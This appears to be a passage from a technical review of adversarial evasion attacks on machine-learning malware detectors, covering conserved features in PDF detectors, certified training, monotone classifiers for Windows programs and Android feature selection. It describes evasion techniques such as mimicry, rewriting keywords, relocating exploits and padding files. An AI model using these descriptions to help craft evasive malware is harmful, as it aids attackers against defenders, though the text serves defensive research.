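Fixing more features did not consistently raise the figure for either detector. For SL2013, fixing none gave 62%, fixing the four that involve JavaScript gave 100%, and fixing all eight gave 87%. For Hidost, fixing the JavaScript features gave a lower figure than fixing none. Each added restriction keeps the training vectors closer to working malware, but it also gives the simulated attacker fewer options, so training may leave weaknesses undiscovered. This trade-off could raise or lower the figure, but it doesn't explain why the results for two such similar detectors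 moved in opposite directions.

A defender who cannot know in advance which list will do better has some reason to prefer the automatic one, because its worst result was 87% and the simple rule's was 53%. But these results come from only two detectors with closely related features, so they are weak evidence that the automatic list is better in general.

### The sandbox on both sides

The test seeds were separate from the retraining seeds, so a detector could not succeed by memorising its training files. But the procedure that found the conserved features and the attack that tested the detectors made similar changes to files, and both relied on the Cuckoo sandbox to decide whether a changed file was still malicious.

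A sandbox error can therefore affect both training and evaluation, and make the detector look more robust than it is. If the sandbox consistently misses the malicious behaviour when a certain object is deleted, that object is listed as conserved even though the malware doesn't need it, and the detector learns to rely on it. When EvadeML later deletes the same object, the sandbox misses the behaviour again, so EvadeML discards a file that is still malicious and would have evaded the detector.

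Tong and colleagues' results don't show how often this happened, if it did. Researchers could estimate it by taking the discarded variants that the detector scored as benign and running them in a different sandbox, with other versions of the PDF reader. Any that worked would count as successful evasions and would also identify features that don't belong on the list of conserved features.

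## Testing PDF detectors against attacks they were not trained on

Retraining SL2013 on examples from EvadeML raised its evasion robustness to 96%, but EvadeML also produced the test files. A detector can learn to recognise EvadeML's edits and still miss files changed in other ways.

An attack may also fail because its search was poor. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) retrained a neural network on altered feature vectors and then attacked it by following gradients. The network caught 84.6% of the malicious vectors when the attacker could add content under any one of the 42 branches that start at a PDF's root, and 94.7% when the attacker could add content under all 42 at once. The second attacker can do everything the first can, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. The search apparently did worse because it had more choices.

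The attacker's knowledge also matters. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) discusses systems that use a second detector to find altered files. An oblivious attacker tries to evade only the malware detector, while an adaptive attacker tries to evade both. This distinction also applies to conserved features, since an attacker who knows that a detector relies on them can look for ways around them.

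### Five further attacks

Tong and colleagues ran five more attacks on their finished detectors.

Mimicry makes a malicious PDF resemble a chosen benign one. The attacker knows which features the detector uses but does not need to know the model. For each of the 100 test seeds, the attacker picks 30 benign PDFs to imitate, combines the features of each with those of the malware, and turns each combination into a real PDF by injecting content. The attacker keeps the version that the detector scores as most benign, and the Cuckoo sandbox checks that this version still works.

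Mimicry+ is a stronger version that Tong and colleagues wrote. It imitates the 30 benign files that the target detector scores as most benign, so the attacker also needs those scores. It runs all 30 results in the sandbox before choosing among them, whereas the original could waste an attempt by picking a broken file. Both versions are specific to PDFRate.

MalGAN trains one neural network to imitate the target detector and another to add features to malicious feature vectors, using the imitation to learn which additions work. The attacker knows which features the detector uses and sees its decisions, but not its weights. Tong and colleagues class MalGAN as realizable because it only adds features, which an attacker can do for SL2013 or Hidost by adding the matching objects to a PDF. This is plausible, but nobody built or opened those PDFs, so the results leave out any side effects of adding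 the objects.

Reverse Mimicry inserts a malicious script into a benign PDF, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the detector. Tong and colleagues took 500 such files from earlier work by Davide Maiorca, Igino Corona and Giorgio Giacinto and kept the 376 that behaved maliciously in the sandbox. According to Chen and colleagues, the earlier attack put the same script into different documents. The 376 files therefore differ much more in the surrounding document than in the malware.

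For the custom attack, Tong and colleagues rewrote certain names inside malicious PDFs in an alternative form that the format allows. A PDF reader treats both forms alike, but Mimicus, the program that extracts PDFRate's features, recognises only the usual one. Tong and colleagues describe the attack as needing no knowledge of the detector, which is true of running it, but its designer has to know or guess how the extractor reads names. The attack changes real files, which should still run as before in a reader that follows the format, though Tong and colleagues do not report checking this in a sandbox.

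### Results by training method

The table shows the share of attacks each detector withstood. Most of the exact values come from labelled charts in Tong and colleagues' conference slides. The slides label one detector only as "structure-based", but its other figures match Hidost's. A dash means neither the paper nor the slides give a number.

| Attack | Detector | Retrained on EvadeML | Feature-space retraining | Feature-space, conserved features fixed |
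|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry+ | PDFRate-R | 6% | 100% | Undefined |
| Mimicry+ | PDFRate-B | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| MalGAN | SL2013, Hidost, PDFRate-B | 0% in most cases | – | 100% |
| Reverse Mimicry | PDFRate-R | 32% | 100% | Undefined |
| Reverse Mimicry | PDFRate-B | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| Reverse Mimicry | Hidost | 28% | 47% | 97% |
| Custom | PDFRate-R | 30% | 100% | Undefined |
| Custom | PDFRate-B | – | 100% | 98% |

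(For PDFRate-B, "retrained on EvadeML" means the original detector, because EvadeML never evaded it and so gave it nothing to retrain on.)

The table omits the original Mimicry attack because its results appear only as a chart. That attack had little effect on the detectors retrained on EvadeML, so testing with it alone would have made PDFRate-R look robust. But PDFRate-R withstood only 6% of attacks from Mimicry+, which uses the same idea with a better choice of files to imitate.

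Tong and colleagues conclude that retraining on one real attack can fail badly against others, while feature-space retraining with conserved features protects more generally. The evidence supports the first claim well. The comparison between the two methods is less conclusive because retraining SL2013 on EvadeML added at most 400 files, while feature-space retraining added thousands of vectors. Retraining on a larger and more varied set of real attacks might have reduced the difference, though it would have taken a lot of computing time.

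### When the detector stops measuring the conserved part

The same tests exposed two ways around conserved features, most visibly in the detectors that used nothing else.

Reverse Mimicry evaded the conserved-only versions of SL2013 and Hidost in a fair number of cases. For Hidost, the retrained detector was nearly 20% more robust than the conserved-only version, so the conserved-only version withstood roughly 80% of the attacks. The injected script sat at paths that the detectors do not count. If a script's path is too rare to be among SL2013's features, all of SL2013's script features stay at 0, but the script still runs.

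The custom attack was worse for PDFRate-B. Its feature extractor doesn't recognise JavaScript keywords written in their alternative form, so it misses the two conserved features that record them. The version that used only conserved features withstood none of the attacks.

In both cases the malware kept the part it needed, and only the detector's measurement of that part changed. The deletion and replacement tests couldn't have caught this because they never write the same object differently or move it. A third test could make these changes. If the malware still works afterward but the feature has dropped to 0, the feature doesn't belong on the list until someone fixes the extractor.

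The easier repair is to convert every name to one standard form before counting anything. Paths that the detector doesn't count are harder to deal with, and Tong and colleagues suggest that detectors based on structural paths may be inherently difficult to harden. A feature that records whether a file contains a script, whatever the script's path, would help, although some benign PDFs also contain scripts.

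A parser can also fail on the whole file. Attackers sometimes send malformed PDFs that some PDF readers still open. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, ran six existing parsers on two collections totaling about 65,000 files. Poppler, which Hidost relies on, stopped early on 632 files. The standard version of pdfrw, the library that Tong and colleagues modified for their sandbox procedure, stopped on 4,640. Robust features do not help if a detector cannot extract them from a file. Liu and colleagues also say that alternative spellings remain a problem for both keyword counts and structural paths.

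### Why did retraining survive?

PDFRate-B withstood 98% of the custom attacks after retraining with its conserved features fixed, even though the attack had hidden some of those features. Tong and colleagues call this remarkable. They attribute it to the conserved features, which anchor the simulated attack to real malware during training, and to the finished detector's use of many other features. They add that conserved features may be only part of the solution.

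If anchoring conserved features makes detectors robust, detectors retrained without it should do worse. Hidost did, withstanding 47% of the Reverse Mimicry attacks after ordinary feature-space retraining, compared with 97% when its conserved features were fixed. But both versions of PDFRate withstood 100% of the custom attacks after ordinary retraining, which fixes no conserved features, so anchoring can't be the reason they survived.

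Training on the ordinary simulated attack may have accidentally prepared PDFRate for this one. The simulated attack can delete the script features, so it can produce vectors that look like malware except that they show no script. Such vectors are supposed to be unrealistic, but hiding the script's name from the extractor produces a very similar one, which the retrained detector has already learned to flag. This would explain the 100%, but it explains the 98% less well, because the detector with fixed conserved features was trained on few such vectors, apart from those of malicious files without JavaScript.

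Alternatively, retraining may have made the detectors more likely to flag any file. Each round adds malicious vectors that look fairly benign, which shrinks the region that the detector accepts. Flagging more files can make a detector look more robust, since one that flags every file withstands every attack. Tong and colleagues measured robustness at each detector's ordinary threshold without first setting the detectors to the same false-positive rate, so part of the gain could come from flagging more files. The losses from ordinary retraining at very low false-positive rates also suggest this.

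The attacks may also have been too limited. The custom attack rewrote some names and left the rest of the malware alone, so a detector could still use all the incidental differences between typical malware and ordinary documents. Nobody combined the rewriting with Mimicry+, which removes many of those differences, or used the retrained detector's scores to improve the custom attack.

These explanations can all be partly true, and fairly simple experiments would help separate them. One would compare the detectors at the same false-positive rate. Another would rewrite the names in benign PDFs that contain scripts and count how many the detector then flags. If it flags most of them, it is reacting to the odd combination of features rather than recognising malware.

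### Proofs, and attacks designed for each defence

Chen and colleagues wanted a guarantee that did not depend on any particular attack. They trained neural networks on 3,514 structural-path features and used symbolic interval analysis, which passes the range of feature vectors that a set of permitted changes could produce through the network and calculates a bound on the worst result. If the file would still be classified as malicious at that bound, no attack within the permitted changes can succeed against it. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus the worst-case loss.

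The permitted changes are defined by branches of the PDF tree, because the number of features changed is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Adding benign pages can change up to 1,195 features, but they all lie under /Pages, so this counts as changing one branch. Changing the metadata also counts as one, although it affects at most four features.

One of their networks was trained to withstand any deletion within one branch and any insertion within one branch. It provably withstood the deletions for 99.68% of the malicious test files and the insertions for 91.86%. Its false-positive rate was 0.56%, compared with 0.07% for ordinary training. None of the files had this guarantee when the attacker could insert content under all the branches.

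Chen and colleagues then tried attacks that ignored these limits. An improved version of EvadeML eventually evaded this network from all 495 seeds, but it had to change up to 475 features, compared with up to 133 for the ordinarily trained network.

The improved EvadeML had little success against two other detectors: a set of decision trees whose malicious score cannot fall when an attacker only adds content, and a network with an additional guarantee against insertion anywhere. The search tended to delete the exploit, so the resulting files were no longer malicious. Chen and colleagues therefore wrote an edit that moves the exploit between places in the PDF that can trigger it. With this edit, the attack evaded the decision trees on every seed, changing at most ten features and sometimes only one. Against the network, they combined it with edits spread over many branches, and after three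 weeks the network still caught 44% of the files. The search had stalled by then, so a better attack could push that figure lower.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether feature-space attacks still worked when the altered vectors were turned into real PDFs. When their gradient attack could make unlimited changes, the models caught an average of 0.62% of the altered vectors. For the corresponding PDFs, the figure rose to 94.25%, because the changes had often broken the malware. Another attack evaded the decision trees in feature space for all 3,416 malicious test files, with at most 15 changes each, but none of the resulting PDFs was still malicious. A full-knowledge attack on vectors can therefore greatly understate a detector's robustness, while a limited search among real files can overstate it.

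In their own version of Reverse Mimicry, Chen and colleagues inserted different exploits into a benign file and obtained 250 PDFs that still worked. Neither the ordinary network nor the network with guarantees for a single branch detected any of them. The decision trees detected 48.8%, and the network with the additional insertion guarantee detected 50.8%. Both had false-positive rates of nearly 2%.

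They cite Tong and colleagues but did not attack the conserved-feature detector. Their edit that moves the exploit would be an obvious one to try, because the simulated attacker used to train the detector could not switch between ways of starting a script.

### Re-testing the conserved-feature detector

Liu and colleagues tested the trained Hidost model that Tong and colleagues had released, in which seven conserved features were held fixed during retraining. They confirmed that it behaved as published, with an AUC of 0.9984 compared with 0.9982 in the original work.

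| Test by Liu and colleagues | Result |
|---|---|
| Unaltered malicious PDFs caught, Contagio | 99.75% |
| False-positive rate, Contagio | 4.96% |
| False-positive rate, newer and more varied files | 12.59% |
| Gradient attack on feature vectors, attacks withstood | 94% |
| Genetic attack on feature vectors, attacks withstood | 71% |
| Reverse Mimicry on working files, attacks withstood | Over 50% (from a chart) |

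The false-positive rates are the most damaging result, and the high AUC does not reveal them. The 4.96% on Contagio is higher than the 4% from just checking for JavaScript, although that check missed far more malware. A defender could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss some of the altered files it now catches. This strengthens the suspicion that part of the robustness came from flagging more files of every kind. On newer files the rate rises to 12.59%, which Liu and colleagues attribute to changes in benign PDFs since the training data were collected.

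The Reverse Mimicry result of "over 50%" looks much less favourable than the 97% that Tong and colleagues measured, though it is too vague for a precise comparison. Liu and colleagues made new files from 500 seeds and checked them in a sandbox, while Tong and colleagues used files that an earlier attack had made by repeating one script. The greater variety in Liu and colleagues' malware may explain the difference.

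The two feature-space results are weak evidence of robustness. The gradient attacker had full access to the model and succeeded 6% of the time, while the genetic attacker saw only scores and succeeded 29% of the time. The gradient attacker could have used the genetic method too, so its search must have missed many evasions. It was allowed 1,000 steps, more than Hidost's 961 features. If each step can change one feature, as is apparently the case, the attacker could turn any malicious vector into an exact copy of a benign one, and the detector accepts about 95% of benign files. A competent search would then succeed every time. The gradient attack's 94% failure rate therefore mostly reflects the search getting stuck, which is a known problem with this type of SVM.

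As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack on the conserved-feature detector that uses full knowledge of it to produce working PDFs. Liu and colleagues' gradient attack used full knowledge of the detector but changed only feature vectors, not PDF files. Their Reverse Mimicry attack produced working PDFs without using any knowledge of the detector. It is therefore unknown how well the detector would resist an attacker who had studied it.

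Newer work has mostly moved to other features. Liu and colleagues' own detector represents each PDF as a graph of its objects and uses a language model to represent each object's contents. It caught every Reverse Mimicry file, with a false-positive rate of 0.07% on Contagio. Its robustness depends heavily on how it is built and trained. It caught only 42% of the Reverse Mimicry files when they pretrained the language model on 20,000 files instead of 65,000, and none without the graph.

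*VAPD* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2025) trains a model only on benign files and detects malicious ones because the model reconstructs them poorly. It reports better robustness than earlier detectors under four attack frameworks, which covered both feature vectors and files. *Evasion-Resistant PDF Malware Detection Using Statistical Byte-Level Features* (Anvitha, 2026, master's thesis) uses statistics from a PDF's decompressed content, which stay the same when an attacker only repacks the file. It reports no evasions under nine kinds of structural change, but it simulated these changes at the feature level.

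### A test for a claimed robust feature set

Someone who wants to check such a claim could proceed as follows.

1. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate and set every detector to it, using recent benign files. Include a very simple detector in the comparison, such as one that only checks for scripts.
2. For each feature that is supposed to be robust, write the same working content in other forms and other places, and see whether the feature's value changes. Count the files that the parser cannot read, and decide what the detector should do with them.
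3. Run attacks that played no part in choosing the features or training the detector. *Leveraging Adversarial Samples for Enhanced Classification of Malicious and Evasive PDF Files* lists public collections of PDFs made with EvadeML, Mimicry, Reverse Mimicry and an attack that confuses parsers.
4. Give an attacker the feature list, the model and a description of the training. Ask for one attack on each assumption behind the defence, and then for combinations of those attacks.
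5. Check the altered files in a different sandbox from the one that helped to select the features, and count broken malware separately from malware that the detector caught.
6. Check the attacks themselves. Success should not fall when the attacker gets more knowledge, more time or more permitted changes. If it does, improve the search before trusting the robustness figure.
7. Report the number of changes and the time that each successful evasion took, along with the share of attacks that failed.

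## Using features that attackers can raise but not lower

Conserved features, which malware cannot lose without breaking, worked reasonably well for PDFs. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Pierre-François Gimenez, Sarath Sivaprasad and Mario Fritz doubt that a defender could find a similar set for Windows programs, because attackers can at least partly change almost every static feature (one measured without running the program).

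The two positions assume different attackers. A PDF reader looks for scripts in a few places fixed by the format, and Tong and colleagues' deletion tests rely on the malware needing one of those places. This assumption holds up against EvadeML's random edits, but less well against attackers who move the exploit or spell its keywords differently. Someone writing a Windows program has even more freedom, because the program's own code determines how it does its work and can often do it in several ways.

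Gimenez and colleagues therefore set a weaker requirement, that an attacker can raise a feature's value but not lower it. They call such a feature monotone. For example, an attacker can easily add calls to harmless functions but may not be able to remove the calls that the malware needs, so the total number of calls can go up but not down. WAFS tended to select features of this kind, without being explicitly required to, when its simulated attacker could only add PDF keywords.

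### Why additions cannot lower the score

Monotone features need a detector to match. Write x ≤ x′ if no feature is lower in x′ than in x. A detector f is monotone if x ≤ x′ always implies f(x) ≤ f(x′), so its score never falls when a feature rises. Suppose it flags a malicious program with features x, and the attacker makes changes that can only raise features. Then x ≤ x′, and therefore

0 < f(x) ≤ f(x′).

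The detector also flags the changed program. This holds for any number of changes, even if the attacker knows every detail of the detector. It does not help with malware that the detector missed before the changes.

In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) also credit Gimenez and colleagues with the converse, that a detector must be monotone if it resists all additions. If its decision were not monotone, some permitted addition would change a program's label from flagged to benign, letting it evade detection.

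Making a linear detector monotone only requires forbidding negative weights. The harder part is finding features that meet the condition. The feature set EMBER includes a histogram of the 256 possible byte values in a file. According to *EMBER* (2018), the paper that introduced it, the software first counts each value and then converts the counts to shares of the total. Suppose a 10,000-byte program contains 2,000 bytes of a value typical of malware, and the attacker appends 10,000 zeros that never run:

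| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Count of the suspicious value | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Its share of the file | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Score from the count: 0.001 × count − 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score from the share: 10 × share − 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Both rules are monotone, but only the count is a monotone feature. The attacker evades the rule that uses the share by making additions that lower it. Additions cannot lower the count, but an attacker could lower it by compressing or rewriting the program.

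### The first monotone malware detector

The approach goes back to *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, by Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018). They started from an earlier detector with 13 categories of features, taken from reports by VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines and runs them in a sandbox. For each category, they asked which changes an attacker could easily make without risking the malware's function. They dropped five categories, including the network addresses a program contacts and the metadata in its header, because attackers can change these features in either direction or because the features could not fit into a monotone model. This left about 100,000 of 200,000 features.

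Several of the remaining categories became monotone only after they redefined the features:

| Information | Original features | Monotone version |
|---|---|---|
| Imported libraries | Separate features for libraries named in the file and those loaded as it runs | One feature for either |
| Packers, which hide a program's contents | One per packer | 1 if the program uses any packer |
| Number of file operations | Counts | 1 if there are at least 2, 4, 8 and so on |
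| Digital signatures | One per signer | 1 if a particular trusted signer has not signed the program |

Because the two kinds of import are merged, switching from one to the other changes nothing. A monotone detector can also use evidence that a file is benign, such as a signature, as long as attackers cannot forge it. Malware authors can remove a signature from Microsoft but presumably cannot obtain one. For the same reason, Incer and colleagues accepted only well-known signers who, in the training data, had signed at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones.

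(The list of their detector's most important features includes names such as FileWrittenCountFeature_2_4. If that name means "between two and four files written", the feature is not monotone, since writing more files would switch it off.)

Incer and colleagues trained a set of decision trees with XGBoost, a standard program that can enforce monotonicity by limiting the predictions in each branch. They used scans of about 1.1 million programs from 2011 to 2014. For each of five dates, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. On average, the ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% of malware with a false-positive rate of 0.9%, while the monotone detector caught 61.9% with a false-positive rate of 1.0%.

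They describe this loss of about 13 percentage points as a tradeoff for security. The loss ranged from 8 points at one date to almost 20 at the last. Because they changed the features and the algorithm together, it is unclear how much of the loss came from discarding half the features and how much from the constraint.

They also did not attack either detector, so the case for the monotone one's security depends on the proof and on their judgements about what attackers can do. Some of those judgements are debatable. For instance, they treat a file access as hard to remove but concede that an attacker may find another way to achieve the same result.

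To recover some of the loss, the researchers flagged a program if either the monotone detector or an ordinary one flagged it. One pair caught about 73% of malware with a false-positive rate of 1.1%. The monotone detector accounted for 56 of those percentage points, and attackers cannot evade it by adding features. Only the ordinary detector caught the other 17 points, so an attacker could still get those programs through. This seems a sensible way to use a monotone detector, since it loses little detection when nobody is attacking. However, false alarms from both detectors count toward the same limit, so each must run at a stricter threshold.

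*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applied the same idea to logs of what a program does as it runs. New lines in the log can raise but never lower the estimated probability that the program is malicious. An attacker therefore cannot hide an attack by adding harmless activity, and a flagged program stays flagged.

### Where the loss comes from

The toy PDF detector from the beginning gives a weight of −1.5 to metadata and −0.5 to the page count. A monotone version has to drop both. With the other weights and the threshold unchanged, the small malicious PDF scores 1.5, and adding metadata no longer helps its author. But a harmless form with metadata and an opening script, which used to score −0.5, now also scores 1.5. Raising the threshold to let the form through would let the malware through too.

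If a benign file equals or exceeds a malicious one on every feature, no monotone detector can flag the malicious file without also flagging the benign one. Herzog and colleagues appear to have counted such cases in a large collection of Android apps. They put the share of malware affected at 32% with a vocabulary of 10,000 features, 14% with 100,000 features, and 3% when the detector could use every text string that the extraction software found.

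A monotone detector can catch a malicious file that has a rare property no benign file shares. This is a reason to give the detector many features, since a short list is less likely to include that property. The loss in F1 from making a detector monotone also depends heavily on the design. It ranged from 23% to 65% when Herzog and colleagues made monotone versions of existing detectors.

### Learning the features from attacks

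Gimenez and colleagues first chose 40 features by hand, which required a risk analysis and a good knowledge of what attackers can do. They acknowledge that another domain would need its own expert. Their threat model is a set of transformations that alter a program without changing what it does, such as adding API calls (requests to the operating system). The attacker can apply these transformations in any order, any number of times. A feature is monotone under this model if none of the transformations can lower its value.

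Their automatic alternative begins with examples of attacks. For each example they subtract the original program's features from those of the altered version, which gives a perturbation vector

δ = φ(altered program) − φ(original program).

The simplest way to use these vectors is perturbation vector (PV) feature selection, which keeps a feature only if its entry in δ is zero or positive in every example. Training a monotone detector on the remaining features then gives the guarantee above for the kinds of change that the examples contain.

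PV selection is strict, because a single example can eliminate a feature. Suppose API calls A and B do the same job, and a program calls A three times and B once. An attacker who replaces two of the calls to A with calls to B changes the counts from (3, 1) to (1, 3). PV selection then discards the count of A because it has fallen. If an attacker makes the opposite swap in another example, PV selection discards the count of B too, and the detector no longer has a feature for either call. But the first swap leaves the sum of the two counts unchanged at 4.

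Their main proposal, ERDALT ("Empirically Robust by Design with Adversarial Linear Transformation"), can find such sums. It is a neural network whose first layer, L, calculates weighted sums of the original features. Training constrains the weights of L so that L(δ) ≥ 0 for every known perturbation vector δ. The rest of the network is monotone in those sums.

The API swap shows how the constraint works. Let w_A and w_B be the weights of the two counts in one of the sums. The first swap has δ = (−2, +2), so the constraint is

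−2w_A + 2w_B ≥ 0,

which means that w_B must be at least as large as w_A. The opposite swap requires w_A to be at least as large as w_B. With both in the training data, the weights have to be equal, and the network can only use the total number of calls. If attackers only ever replaced A with B, the network could give B more weight than A.

Incer and colleagues merged imports by hand for the same reason, and Li and Vorobeychik merged variants of words. ERDALT can discover which features to merge if someone supplies examples of the substitutions.

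If an attacker makes several known changes in a row, the total change in the features is the sum of their vectors. Because L is linear, its output changes by L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + …, and none of these terms is negative. The inputs to the monotone part therefore cannot fall, and neither can the score. This guarantee covers any combination or repetition of known changes. However, it requires the complete list of possible perturbations to be finite and known during training, and a real defender has only a sample of them.

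### The test on Windows programs

Gimenez and colleagues trained their detectors on 12,000 malicious programs from 120 malware families and 12,000 benign programs. They tested on 4,611 benign programs and 55,000 malicious ones from 550 other families, so the detectors had to recognise unfamiliar malware. To test robustness, they took 200 correctly flagged malicious programs and ran eight attacks from the secml-malware software package, which alter a program without changing what it does. Each attack could use only the detector's output and was limited to 60 seconds.

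The table gives the AUC and the share of the 200 programs for which all eight attacks failed. (The paper defines robustness as the share evaded by at least one attack, but its discussion makes clear that a higher figure is better.)

| Detector | Robustness: EMBER | Robustness: hand-picked | AUC: EMBER | AUC: hand-picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 81.0% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 94.6% |
| Boosted trees | 75.0% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 92.3% |
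| Monotone boosted trees | 73.5% | 100% | 92.7% | 76.2% |
| Neural network | 82.0% | 100% | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| Monotone neural network | 71.5% | 100% | 87.4% | 69.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0% | 93.5% | 88.6% | 83.7% |

The choice of features affected robustness far more than the choice of algorithm. Every detector became more robust with the hand-picked set. Gimenez and colleagues prefer the random forest, whose AUC fell by only 1.6 points, although it then ranked a benign program above a malicious one in 5.4% of pairs instead of 3.8%.

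On EMBER, both monotone detectors were less robust than their ordinary counterparts, perhaps because attackers can lower some features, such as those in the byte histogram. A monotone detector doesn't protect against such changes, and it may even help the attacker, since lowering a feature can never raise the score.

With the hand-picked features, the monotone detectors withstood every attack but lost a great deal of accuracy. The random forest and the ordinary network withstood the attacks as well or nearly as well, and detected much more malware. However, nothing guarantees that their scores won't fall when a feature rises, so an attack designed to exploit this might succeed where the eight attacks did not. A defender therefore has to choose between a detector proven to resist attacks that only raise features and a more accurate one that has only done well in tests.

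In the second comparison, each protection method was applied to EMBER with the same 1,033 attack examples. The benchmark was adversarial training, which adds the altered programs to the training data, labeled as malware.

| Protection | Detector | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV feature selection | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
| PV feature selection | Monotone boosted trees | 86.7% | 100% |
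| PV feature selection | Boosted trees | 93.8% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | Random forest | 97.6% | About 95% |
| Adversarial training | Monotone boosted trees | 92.7% | About 95% |
| Adversarial training | Boosted trees | 97.6% | About 95% |
| ERDALT | Neural network | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT and adversarial training | Neural network | 85.5% | 100% |

PV selection did slightly better than the expert on both measures when each used a random forest. This is some of the clearest evidence so far that a simple automatic procedure can find robust features, at least when it has examples of the attacks it will face.

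The case for ERDALT itself is weaker. According to Help Net Security's *New framework aims to outsmart malware evasion tricks* (2025), it outperformed adversarial training, but the figures show about the same robustness and, for two of the three adversarially trained detectors, a clearly higher AUC without ERDALT. The comparison is partly unfair to ERDALT because it uses a neural network, which was the weaker kind of detector on EMBER from the start. Against an unprotected network it improved both measures, and removing its parts one at a time shows that it needs both:

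| First layer with weighted sums | Monotone network | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Yes | No | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| No | Yes | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 93.0% | 96.0% |

ERDALT's 96.0% means that eight programs evaded detection. The proof rules out evasion through known changes, so either the attacks changed features in ways that the training examples did not cover, or training did not satisfy the constraint exactly.

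A perfect score on 200 programs is compatible with a true rate of about 98%. One minute per attack is also very little compared with the three weeks that Chen and colleagues spent on one PDF detector. The paper reports only AUC, so it does not show how much malware these detectors would catch at the 1% false-positive rate that Incer and colleagues used, or at a lower one.

### What the examples leave out

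Both automatic methods evaluate features using only the attacks they are given. PV selection kept all of EMBER's features for exports, the functions that a program offers to other programs. This is probably because the attacks never lowered these features, but an attacker might still be able to. The first definition of conserved features had the same flaw.

ERDALT's treatment of bytes raises a similar doubt. PV selection kept none of the byte features, while ERDALT kept 84.9% of them, and Gimenez and colleagues conclude that ERDALT combines fragile features into robust ones. But byte shares always add up to 1, so a weighted sum of them is an average of the weights. Unless all the weights are equal, appending enough of the byte with the lowest weight lowers the average. So no useful sum of byte shares alone can withstand an attacker who can append any byte. ERDALT may have learned sums that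 withstand the padding in its examples, or it may have offset the drop with another feature, such as file size.

In one category, ERDALT's selection is far from a superset of PV selection's, although they describe it as roughly one. PV selection kept 44.5% of the features there and ERDALT kept 66.5%, but only 22.2% of the features were in both selections. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 30%.

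Microsoft notes, in an account that cites Incer and colleagues, that an attacker would have to remove malicious features to evade a monotone model. Some malware already does something close to this. Aditya Sood, a security executive at the networking company Aryaka, told Help Net Security that the malware families TrickBot and PlugX hide the names of the functions they call. They store a hash of each name, a short code calculated from it, and look up the matching function only when the program runs. A detector that reads names from the file would find fewer of them, although the program still calls the same functions. Adding the counts of equivalent calls wouldn't help, because the total would also fall. Incer and colleagues' merged imports might still include the libraries, if the sandbox records the program loading them.

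Chen and colleagues had already evaded monotone decision trees for PDFs by moving the exploit within the file. Like the API swap, this lowers one feature and raises another. Given examples of moved exploits, ERDALT might learn to add up the features for all the places that can start a script. Trying this would directly test whether ERDALT works beyond Windows programs.

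## Choosing robust features for Android apps and web domains

An Android app is a package containing code, resources and a manifest, a file that lists the app's components and the permissions it needs. Malware authors can easily add to the package, for instance by requesting a permission the app never uses or including code that never runs, but removing something the malware needs is harder. Monotone features therefore look promising for Android. Researchers have also tried smaller feature sets and sets that favour features that are hard to change.

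### DREBIN's features

DREBIN, the linear detector that Pierazzi and colleagues attacked, extracts features from an app without running it. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) lists the eight groups of features. Four come from the manifest: the hardware the app uses, the permissions it requests, the names of its components (such as screens and background services), and its intent filters, which declare the kinds of request the app responds to. The other four come from the code: calls to restricted functions, the permissions the code actually uses, calls to suspicious functions, and network addresses.

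Each feature is 1 if the app has the item and 0 if it does not. A training set of 75,000 apps produced 1,461,078 features. Android has a limited number of permissions, but developers can invent component names and network addresses freely, so these two groups presumably account for most of these features.

Experiments often keep only the 10,000 features with the most weight in a linear model. This is embedded selection, which picks features for accuracy regardless of how easily an attacker can change them.

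### Favouring features that are hard to change

*SecureDroid* (2017), by Lingwei Chen, Shifu Hou and Yanfang Ye, was an early attempt to account for the attacker's effort when selecting features. It weighs each feature's importance to the detector against how hard it is to manipulate. Important features that are easy to change are less likely to be selected, because an attacker would change them first.

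Suppose a permission and a function call both have a weight of 1.2, but changing the permission takes 1 unit of effort and changing the call takes 4. Dividing weight by effort gives 1.2 for the permission and 0.3 for the call, so the call is the better choice because its ratio is lower. Selecting by accuracy alone would rank the two features equally. SecureDroid also combines several detectors trained on features selected this way, to recover accuracy that a single detector might lose.

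This takes much less computation than WAFS, which requires attacking a new detector for every candidate feature set. But someone has to specify how hard each feature is to change, and those values can go out of date. For example, a function call seems hard to remove if the malware needs it, but it becomes easy to change once an attacker has a tool that hides the call from the detector while still letting the malware make it.

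### RAMDA's 379 features

*Robust Android Malware Detection against Adversarial Example Attacks* (2021), by Heng Li and colleagues, introduces RAMDA. It uses only 379 features, all drawn from API calls, intents and permissions, which DREBIN also records. It leaves out network addresses and component names, which attackers can change without affecting what the malware does.

According to the 2021 paper, RAMDA resisted seven kinds of attack better than 11 other detectors designed for robustness. Besides using only 379 features, RAMDA has an unusual learning algorithm. One of its two neural networks learns to compress and reconstruct the features, and the other classifies the app. Because the comparison was between complete detectors, it does not show how much of the robustness came from the small number of features.

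### Seven algorithms on three feature sets

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) can separate the two because it trains seven learning algorithms, including RAMDA's, on each of three feature sets: 10,000 DREBIN features, RAMDA's 379, and a set called APIGraph. APIGraph starts from DREBIN's features but groups API calls that do similar jobs, which helps detectors stay accurate as Android changes. *REPLICANT* reports 379,680 attack evaluations and describes itself as the largest study of malware evasion to date.

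The attack learns by trial and error which pieces of code from benign apps to add to a malicious one, and when to submit the modified app to the detector. The attacker sees only whether the detector labels the app malicious or benign, and can submit each app up to 20 times. The attacker trains a surrogate detector on separate data to practise on.

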